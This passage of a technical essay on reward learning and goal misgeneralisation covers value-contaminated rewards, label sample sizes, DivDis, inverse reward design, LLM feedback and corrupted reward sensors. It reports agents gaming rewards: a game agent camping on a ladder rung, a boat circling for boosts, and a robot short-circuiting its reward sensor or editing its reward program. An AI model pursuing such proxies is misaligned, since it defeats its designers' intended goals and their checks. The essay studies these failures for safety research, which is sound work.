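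Skalse and Abate also prove that no error is harmless in a model that distinguishes rewards only as finely as the engineer needs. The mistake about β was harmless because it affected only the scale, which the model extracts but the engineer can ignore. Learning the model of the person from the same data does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), cited by Skalse and Abate, showed that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that favors simple explanations.

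### Means mistaken for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines one wrong model. The standard way to learn a reward from comparisons assumes that people judge a run by the rewards collected in it, but people may judge it by those rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. The paper proves that if people compare single steps in this way, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. With longer runs, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

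The paper's main example has three states, which we can call the waiting room, the stepping stone and the goal. An agent trying to leave the waiting room takes a long time, say 15 steps on average. It then reaches the stepping stone, where it can stay or move on, and each step there gives a reward of −1. The goal gives a reward of 20 and sends the agent back to the waiting room. A full cycle takes 17 steps and gives a total reward of 19, an average of 1.12 per step, which is the best possible.

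If we set the waiting room's value at 0, the stepping stone has a value of about 16.8 and the goal about 18.9. Now suppose the learned reward is 80% reward and 20% value:

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 16.8 | 2.6 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

Under the learned reward, the full cycle averages 1.3 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 2.6, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average. With a larger prize and a longer wait, even a tiny share of value in the mixture has this effect.

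Potential shaping with Φ = V would have been harmless, because it adds γV(s′) − V(s), which subtracts the bonus when the agent leaves a promising state. The mixture adds only V(s), so the agent can collect the bonus again at every step.

According to the paper, an environment is vulnerable when an agent cannot return often to the states with high reward but can return often to some state that has a high value and a poor reward. In the corridor, this mistake would not cause failure if the agent could stop on the coin, which has the highest value of all. It did cause failure in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. A reward model trained on human feedback gave high scores for the climb, and the agent stayed on the top rung. The paper cautions that learned rewards in real settings are unlikely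 to be exact mixtures of this kind, and that its theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example.

### How many success labels are enough

A direct label avoids most of this inference, because a person simply marks a situation as a success or a failure. Suppose an engineer fixes a goal interpretation, draws n situations independently from some distribution, and asks people to label them. If the interpretation is wrong in at least a share ε of situations, the chance that all n labels agree with it is at most

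(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

Setting the right side equal to δ gives n = ln(1/δ) / ε. If n labels all agree with the interpretation, the engineer can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that its error rate is below ε.

| Error rate to rule out | Labels for 95% confidence | Labels for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 47 |
| 1% | 300 | 461 |
| 0.1% | 2,996 | 4,606 |

If one label disagrees, the engineer needs about 474 labels instead of 300 to show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 1%. The engineer must also fix the interpretation before looking at the labels. To choose whichever of 1,000 candidates agrees with every label, the engineer should replace δ with δ/1,000, which raises the number from 300 to about 990. The labels must also be correct. If they come from the success test used in training, 300 agreements show only that the critic has learned that test.

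### The agent leaves the sampled distribution

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the situations were drawn. Suppose the coin is outside cell 4 in one situation out of 1,000. An engineer who labels 300 random situations has a 74% chance of never seeing the coin outside cell 4. The conclusion that errors affect fewer than 1% of situations is correct, but the agent still fails whenever the coin is outside that cell.

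Optimisation can then make the rare case common. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, people train a reward model on one distribution and use it where the optimised policy concentrates. Training like that of the drawer-opening robot reweights each run by e^(r/β), where β is once more the weight of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Suppose a flawed kind of run makes up 0.1% of the total, and the reward model wrongly scores it 7β above all others. Its weight grows by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,097, so its share rises to

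0.001 × 1,097 / (0.999 + 0.001 × 1,097) = 52%

If optimisation makes no situation more than C times as common, it can raise an error rate of ε to at most Cε. Here C is about 523, so guaranteeing an error rate below 1% after optimisation would take about 157,000 labels from the original distribution instead of 300. If the new policy reaches situations that the original one never did, no number of labels from the original distribution can guarantee this.

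*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the *reward-model generalisation gap* as the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the optimised policy's distribution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tries to reduce this gap by repeatedly retraining the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers resemble the current policy's. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting uses only existing human comparisons, so it cannot supply a preference about a kind of answer that those comparisons don't cover.

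### Low error and high regret

A reward model can therefore be accurate on average over a fixed dataset and still lead to the worst possible behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses once among 1,000 actions. One of them breaks the robot and is worth 0, and the best of the others is worth 0.9. The reward model scores the other 999 actions correctly but gives the harmful one a score of 1. If the data cover all actions equally, the model's average error is 0.001. The agent picks the harmful action, so its regret is 0.9.

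This can happen only when the agent can choose a bad action that is rare in the data. The rarer that action is, the lower the average error can be while the agent still fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applies similar arithmetic to policies, which can earn nearly optimal average reward while failing in rare levels.

Good coverage gives a guarantee in the other direction. If every step makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is e, no single reward can be off by more than e/p. The total reward of any policy is then off by at most e / (p(1 − γ)). The agent may overrate its own policy by that much and underrate the best one by as much again, so

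regret ≤ 2e / (p(1 − γ))

With 1,000 equally common steps and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing regret below 1 requires an average error of no more than 0.000005. For comparison, the total discounted reward can reach 100 if each step earns between 0 and 1.

The usual measures of distance between rewards can also mislead. Skalse and Abate point out that a very small reward and its negative are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders. They propose distances that first remove the effects of shaping, S′-redistribution and scale. In a given environment, worst-case regret is low if and only if such a distance is small, but calculating the distance requires the intended reward.

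### One label in the corridor

Random sampling wastes labels when an engineer already suspects a particular mistake. Suppose the coin is in cell 2, and the engineer suspects that the goal was specified as "reach cell 4" instead of "reach the coin". Cells 0, 1 and 3 are failures under both goals, so labeling them can't distinguish the two. A label that marks cell 4 as a failure or cell 2 as a success would rule out "reach cell 4".

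The same holds if the labels are unreliable. Suppose a person labels cells correctly 95% of the time and the two readings start out equally likely. If the person marks cell 4 as a failure, the probability of "reach the coin" rises from 50% to 95%, because this label is 19 times as likely under that reading as under the other. If the person marks cell 3 as a failure, the probability stays at 50%, because that label has a 95% chance under both readings.

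An engineer who picks cells at random has a 40% chance of picking a useful one each time and needs six labels to bring the chance of missing both useful cells below 5%. One correct label is enough if the engineer compares the two readings first.

Refuting "reach cell 4" does not prove "reach the coin". If the engineer correctly labelled every cell with the coin in cell 4, and then again with the coin in cell 2, the labels would fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the coin unless it is in cell 1". To exclude every alternative without assuming anything about how the goal generalises, the engineer would need labels for all 25 combinations of agent and coin position.

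## Ways to obtain outside evidence and what each assumes

Labelling all 25 combinations is easy in the corridor, but nobody could label every image that a game or a robot's camera might produce, so engineers look for evidence about the intended goal that takes less work to collect. They can ask a person a few well-chosen questions, study the reward a programmer wrote, ask another AI model, install sensors the agent cannot interfere with, or examine the agent's network. Each option relies on a particular assumption and can fail without warning if that assumption is false.

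### Asking where rival goals disagree

One correct label in cell 4 was enough to reject "reach cell 4", but only because the engineer had already thought of that reading. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) automated the search for alternative readings in classifiers. Their example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds both label these photographs perfectly. A single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert shows which classifier is right.

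Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the classifier. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, to keep three quantities low:

- each head's error on the labelled data
- how much one head's answers reveal about another's on the unlabelled data (their mutual information)
- how far each head's overall mix of answers is from the expected mix

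Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could always give the opposite of another head's answer while relying on the same feature. The mutual information term rules this out, since one head's answers would then completely determine the other's.

The program then ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top-ranked examples, and the program keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

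In one test, every waterbird in the training photographs had water behind it and every landbird had land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Using the labels to pick the better member of an ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0%, presumably because both members had learned to rely on the background. DivDis did worse on celebrity portraits, reaching 55.0% on the hardest group. The best of three competing methods reached 81.1% when all were tuned for that group.

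*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to the CoinRun agent, using an algorithm called ACE. After normal training with the coin at the right-hand end, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward. ACE then produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. A person can choose between them by comparing one high-scoring image for each. The agent trained on the chosen candidate for another 100,000 steps, and Armstrong and colleagues then tested it on 50,000 levels.

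| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

Some of the remaining failures may come from a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it finds its candidates or whether it would find the right ones in a less familiar game. A team that can vary the training levels may not need to ask, since Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

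### When every hypothesis is wrong

DivDis always returns its best-scoring head, even if no head has learned the intended goal. Suppose the corridor agent never visited cell 0 in training, and one head learned "stop in cell 4" while the other learned "stop in either end cell". The coin is now in cell 2, and the intended goal is still to reach it.

| Agent's cell | 0 | 1 | 2 (coin) | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
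| "Stop in cell 4" | failure | failure | failure | failure | success |
| "Stop in either end cell" | success | failure | failure | failure | success |
| Intended goal | failure | failure | success | failure | failure |

The heads disagree only about cell 0, so the program queries that cell. The person correctly answers "failure", and "stop in cell 4" gets a perfect score. Both heads are wrong about cells 2 and 4, but they agree there, so the program queries neither cell.

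When two heads disagree on a yes-or-no question, the answer can't rule out both, because one of them must be right on that question. Labeling a few randomly chosen cells as well would help here, because two of the five cells would expose the error. Lee and colleagues note that random questions need more labels to pick the best head. An engineer who wants to know whether any head is good enough probably needs both random questions and questions on which the heads disagree.

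### The written reward as evidence

A programmer's reward can be a poor description of the intended goal and still contain information about it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the assumption that a programmer chose a reward because it would produce good behaviour in the environments the programmer had in mind. Their method takes the written reward, those environments and a set of possible true rewards. It returns a probability for each true reward:

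P(true | written) ∝ P(true) × P(written | true)

P(written | true) = e^(β × U(written, true)) / sum over all rewards w of e^(β × U(w, true))

U(w, true) is the true reward earned by an agent that optimises w in the training environment, and β measures how reliably the programmer picks a good reward.

Suppose the programmer wrote "−1 per step until the agent is in cell 4" while the coin was in cell 4. The agent starts in cell 2, a run lasts at most 10 steps, and β = 1. The programmer could have meant "coin", "cell 4" or "cell 0", all equally likely at first. If the true goal is the coin or cell 4, writing either "coin" or "cell 4" earns −2 and writing "cell 0" earns −10, so the programmer would write "cell 4" about half the time. If the true goal is cell 0, the programmer would write "cell 4" about once in 3,000 times. The probabilities after seeing the written reward are therefore about 50%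 for the coin, 50% for cell 4 and 0.03% for cell 0.

The inference shows only that the written reward leaves open whether the programmer wanted the coin. The critic trained on that reward does not show this. An agent could then ask a person, or make a plan that is acceptable under both readings. In the experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a programmer assigned rewards to terrain types on a map without lava. On a new map with lava, an agent that took the rewards literally had no reason to avoid the lava, while an agent that planned cautiously across the possible true rewards mostly avoided it.

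The method works less well if the programmer did not foresee what behavior the reward would produce in training. The designers of the boat-racing game did not expect an agent to circle and collect boosts, but under the formula, their reward would count as evidence that they wanted circling. Lowering β allows for such oversights but makes every written reward weaker evidence. The true reward must also be among the candidates, as with DivDis.

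### Feedback from other AI models

Asking people is slow, so some researchers ask a language model instead. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) describes using GPT-4 Turbo to supervise an agent in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. The ordinary reward was correct, but the cheese was always in a region around the upper right corner.

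1. They trained the agent on the ordinary reward for two thirds of its 75 million steps.
2. They gave GPT-4 recordings of 300 runs and asked how this training might fail. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese could not be distinguished from its location.
3. They ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, and GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs.
4. They trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it for the last third of the agent's training, which took place in the original mazes.

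For seven of ten region sizes, the agent found randomly placed cheese more often than an agent trained only on the ordinary reward. For the other three, the two agents found it about equally often. The largest gain came at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, probably because the final stage of training contained no mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The reward model could penalise an agent for going to the corner in such a maze, but correct feedback about a case does little good if the agent never meets that case in training.

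GPT-4 also chose the run shown second in 56% of comparisons and the one shown first in 43%. Nait El Barj and Sautory therefore asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. When the resulting reward model had a clear preference, it matched GPT-4's about 96% of the time, but it missed nearly half of GPT-4's clear preferences. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, not with a person.

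A language model's feedback also depends on what its prompt and training data suggest about the task. Its feedback may reflect the assumption that a mouse in a maze wants cheese or that a game rewards coins, because that is usually true. The team that wanted its agent to walk to the far end of the corridor, regardless of the coin, would need to say so explicitly, or the feedback could push the agent towards the wrong goal.

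A vision-language model that judges success from images, even one that played no part in training, is informative only if it scores the intended outcome differently from the likely mistake. But Robometer scored the wrong drawer almost as highly as the right one.

Suppose a policy always opens the same drawer, and a detector accepts 90% of runs with the right drawer and 85% of runs with the wrong one. Each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of the right drawer by 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. Raising the probability that the drawer is right from 50% to 95% would take 52 independent acceptances in a row. In practice they would not be independent, because the detector would see nearly the same images each time. With a person who accepts only 4% of runs with the wrong drawer, one acceptance would be enough to reach 95%.

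### Sensors that the agent can corrupt

Even an accurate definition of success needs a sensor to apply it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They write the observed reward in state s as

observed reward = C_s(true reward)

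where the function C_s describes what the sensor does in that state. In most states it leaves the reward unchanged, but in the shower it turns every reward into 1.

Without assumptions about C, no agent can learn the true reward. Any world with true rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror world in which a state worth x is worth 1 − x and the sensor reverses this change before applying the original corruption. The readings are the same in both worlds, so an agent acts the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. This argument resembles the proof that no calculation on an ensemble's scores can find a shared error.

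Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier. They assume that some states are safe from corruption, that only a few others are corrupt, that most states have a fairly good true reward, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that treats readings only as evidence about the true reward, much as inverse reward design treats a written reward, can still do almost as badly as possible, losing 0.99 reward per step out of a possible 1 when there are 100 risky states. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that looks best, but the same readings could come from a world where that state is corrupt.

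### Observing a state from somewhere else

An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If its sensor is corrupt in the shower, it therefore cannot check the shower's reward from the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues use the term *decoupled* feedback for cases where an agent in one state can learn the reward of another.

Suppose two states, A and B, each have a reward of 0 or 1, and the sensor is corrupt in at most one of them. An ordinary agent reads 0 in A and 1 in B. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent can read both rewards from both states and gets 0 for A and 1 for B each time, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other answer would require corruption in both states.

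The general theorem says that an agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either

- from at least one state known to be safe, or
- from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that can be corrupt.

With q = 1, three viewpoints are enough because at least two must be correct. Everitt and colleagues suggest that careful human evaluations in a laboratory could meet the first condition. Stories about good and bad behaviour could meet the second, since an agent can hear about a situation from almost anywhere. Watching a supervisor is less reliable. If an agent systematically misperceives the supervisor's actions in one room, and those actions are its only evidence about that room, it may conclude that the supervisor wants to stay there.

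These guarantees cover corruption that depends on where the observer is, but not a mistake about the thing observed. Three cameras in different parts of the corridor could all run software that defines success as "the agent is in cell 4". If the coin were in cell 2, all three would report the same wrong result. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

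An agent may also be able to change the program that computes its reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018) include this case in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. They put the agent's utility and the designer's on a common scale and define misalignment as the average absolute gap between them over the histories that the agent's behaviour produces. Labels collected before deployment can therefore miss a gap that appears only after the agent starts to act.

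When no decoupled feedback is available, an agent can limit the damage by optimising less. Everitt and colleagues analyse *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among all states with observed reward above a threshold. If at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt, and the other favourable assumptions hold, a threshold of about 0.97 keeps the average loss below about 0.06 per step. This works because there are many more good states than corrupt ones. In the corridor, only one cell counts as a success, so the agent has no large group of good states to choose from.

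### Looking for the goal inside the network

The learned goal has to be somewhere in the agent's network, so an engineer might try to read it directly. In a small example where this works, Lee and colleagues trained two heads on images combining a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Maps of the most influential pixels showed that one head used the digit and the other the photograph. Someone who wants a vehicle classifier can choose the right head from a single training image, without any new label. But they have to know that the vehicle matters, since the maps would look the same if the designers had wanted a digit classifier.

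Agents' networks may contain less information to read. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent on levels with the coin at the end, then let it ask for help on levels with randomly placed coins. The mentor was another agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins. They compared several rules for when to ask, each on 1,000 levels.

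Five rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action to decide when to ask for help. The agent collected more coins with each of them than with no help, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. An anomaly detector applied to the agent's internal features did better, but asking at random moments did about as well as the detector and clearly better than the five uncertainty rules. The agent's internal state therefore gave little useful warning that a misplaced coin was a problem.

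To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained a controller on the test levels, using the correct reward, to decide when the agent should ask. They tried two inputs.

| Controller's input | Requests when the coin was visible | Requests when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

The controller that took the image as input learned to send a query when the coin appeared, while the one that took the agent's features learned to send a query near ledges, where coins often were. Both controllers led to far more coins being collected than the other rules did. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the features do not represent the coin at all.

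That conclusion may be too strong. A controller trained by trial and error can fail to use information that is present in the features, and Langosco and colleagues found that the coin had some influence on their agents' behaviour. Training a probe to detect the coin from the same features would be a more direct test. If the probe failed, an engineer who knew that the agent was supposed to collect coins would have strong evidence that its goal was wrong.

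The two teams with identical files would get the same reading of the corridor critic, "high value in cell 4", even if that reading were perfect. Such a reading could still save a lot of labelling, because checking one stated goal against what people want is much easier than guessing which of many goals an agent has learned.

### Errors in the reference

All of these sources can be wrong, and an error in the reference can look like an error in the models under test. Suppose several critics or reward models score the same answers, and an engineer compares their scores with a person's ratings. If an answer's true quality is q and the person rates it q + η, a model with error eᵢ has a measured error of

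(q + eᵢ) − (q + η) = eᵢ − η

Every model's measured error now contains the same −η. Afrin and Shihab work out the consequence for the covariance matrix Σ, a table with the variance of each model's error and the covariance of each pair. If η averages zero, has variance τ² and is independent of the models' errors, then

measured covariance = Σ + τ²11ᵀ

Here 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones, so noise in the reference adds τ² to every entry. An error that all the models really shared would do the same.

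If five models have independent errors of variance 1, the error of their average has variance 0.2. When the engineer compares that average with a reference whose noise has variance 0.5, the measured error variance is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The engineer concludes that the models share a substantial error, although they share none. The models' disagreement stays at 0.8 because its calculation doesn't use the reference.

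A second reference can remove this effect. Let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of two references. The covariance between the models' errors as measured against one and as measured against the other is

Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Σ − Cov(e, η₂) − Cov(η₁, e) + Cov(η₁, η₂)11ᵀ

If the two references' errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors, the last three terms are zero and only Σ remains. Afrin and Shihab show that the errors need only be uncorrelated, provided that this holds for each question separately and that the references' errors average zero. In their simulations, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625 however noisy the references were.

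If the references make the same mistake as the models, the method does not detect it. Suppose five models share an error with variance 0.8, and each also has an independent error with variance 0.2. The error of their average has variance 0.8 + 0.2 / 5 = 0.84. If both references also make the shared error, it cancels in both measurements and the engineer gets 0.04. For example, five critics trained to reach cell 4 and two reference models that also equate "coin" with cell 4 would appear almost free of error, so the wrong goal would go undetected.

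Afrin and Shihab confirmed the formula only on simulated data, and independent references were hard to find. Two reward models from different families ranked answers to maths problems fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended questions the correlation was −0.21, so they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. For the maths problems, Afrin and Shihab also used the known correct answers as one reference and calculated an upper limit on the error's variance. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, far larger than the typical estimate of 0.017. They estimate that a useful limit would require roughly 100,000 pairs.

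### Whether the checking ever ends

A source doesn't have to be perfect to reduce error, so we don't need an endless chain of references, each checking the one before. Suppose we use several sources to judge whether cell 4 is the intended goal, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of three sources is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the majority of nine 2.0%.

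Now suppose each source is still wrong 20% of the time, but half of those mistakes come from a misunderstanding that affects all of them at once. A majority vote of three sources is then wrong 13.1% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is wrong 10.1% of the time. Adding more sources of the same kind can never bring the error rate below 10%. A source that does not share the misunderstanding would be more useful than many that do, though a simple majority vote could still outvote it. An engineer should therefore investigate why a very different source disagrees, even if no other source agrees with it.

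Everitt and colleagues also conclude that agents with several kinds of evidence are likely to be the safest. Their theorem requires either a safe state or a limit on the number of corrupt states. The readings alone cannot confirm either, because readings that are all corrupt in the same way look like readings that are all correct. Confidence in such a limit has to come from knowing how the sensors work and who wrote their software. Similarly, an engineer can measure whether two references make the same mistakes on maths problems with known answers, but has to judge whether the result carries over to questions without known answers.

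| Source of evidence | Main cost | Main assumption | Failure that can go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which rival goals disagree | Examples from the new setting and a few human answers | One of the hypotheses is the intended goal | All hypotheses make the same mistake, so nobody asks about it |
| Written reward | A model of the programmer and a list of possible goals | The programmer foresaw what the reward would do in training | The reward had a loophole in training that the programmer missed |
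| Feedback from another AI model | Many model queries, plus human labels to test the model | The model's idea of success matches the designers' | The model accepts the likely mistake about as often as the right outcome |
| Protected sensors and reports | Extra viewpoints or supervised tests in a safe place | A safe viewpoint exists, or correct viewpoints outnumber corrupt ones | Every sensor applies the same wrong definition of success |
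| Network internals | Access to the network and expert analysis | The tool finds the features that drive behaviour | The reviewer approves a goal that differs from the intended one in a case nobody considered |
| Two references used together | Two sets of ratings, possibly very large | Their errors are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors | Both references share the models' mistake, which then cancels out |
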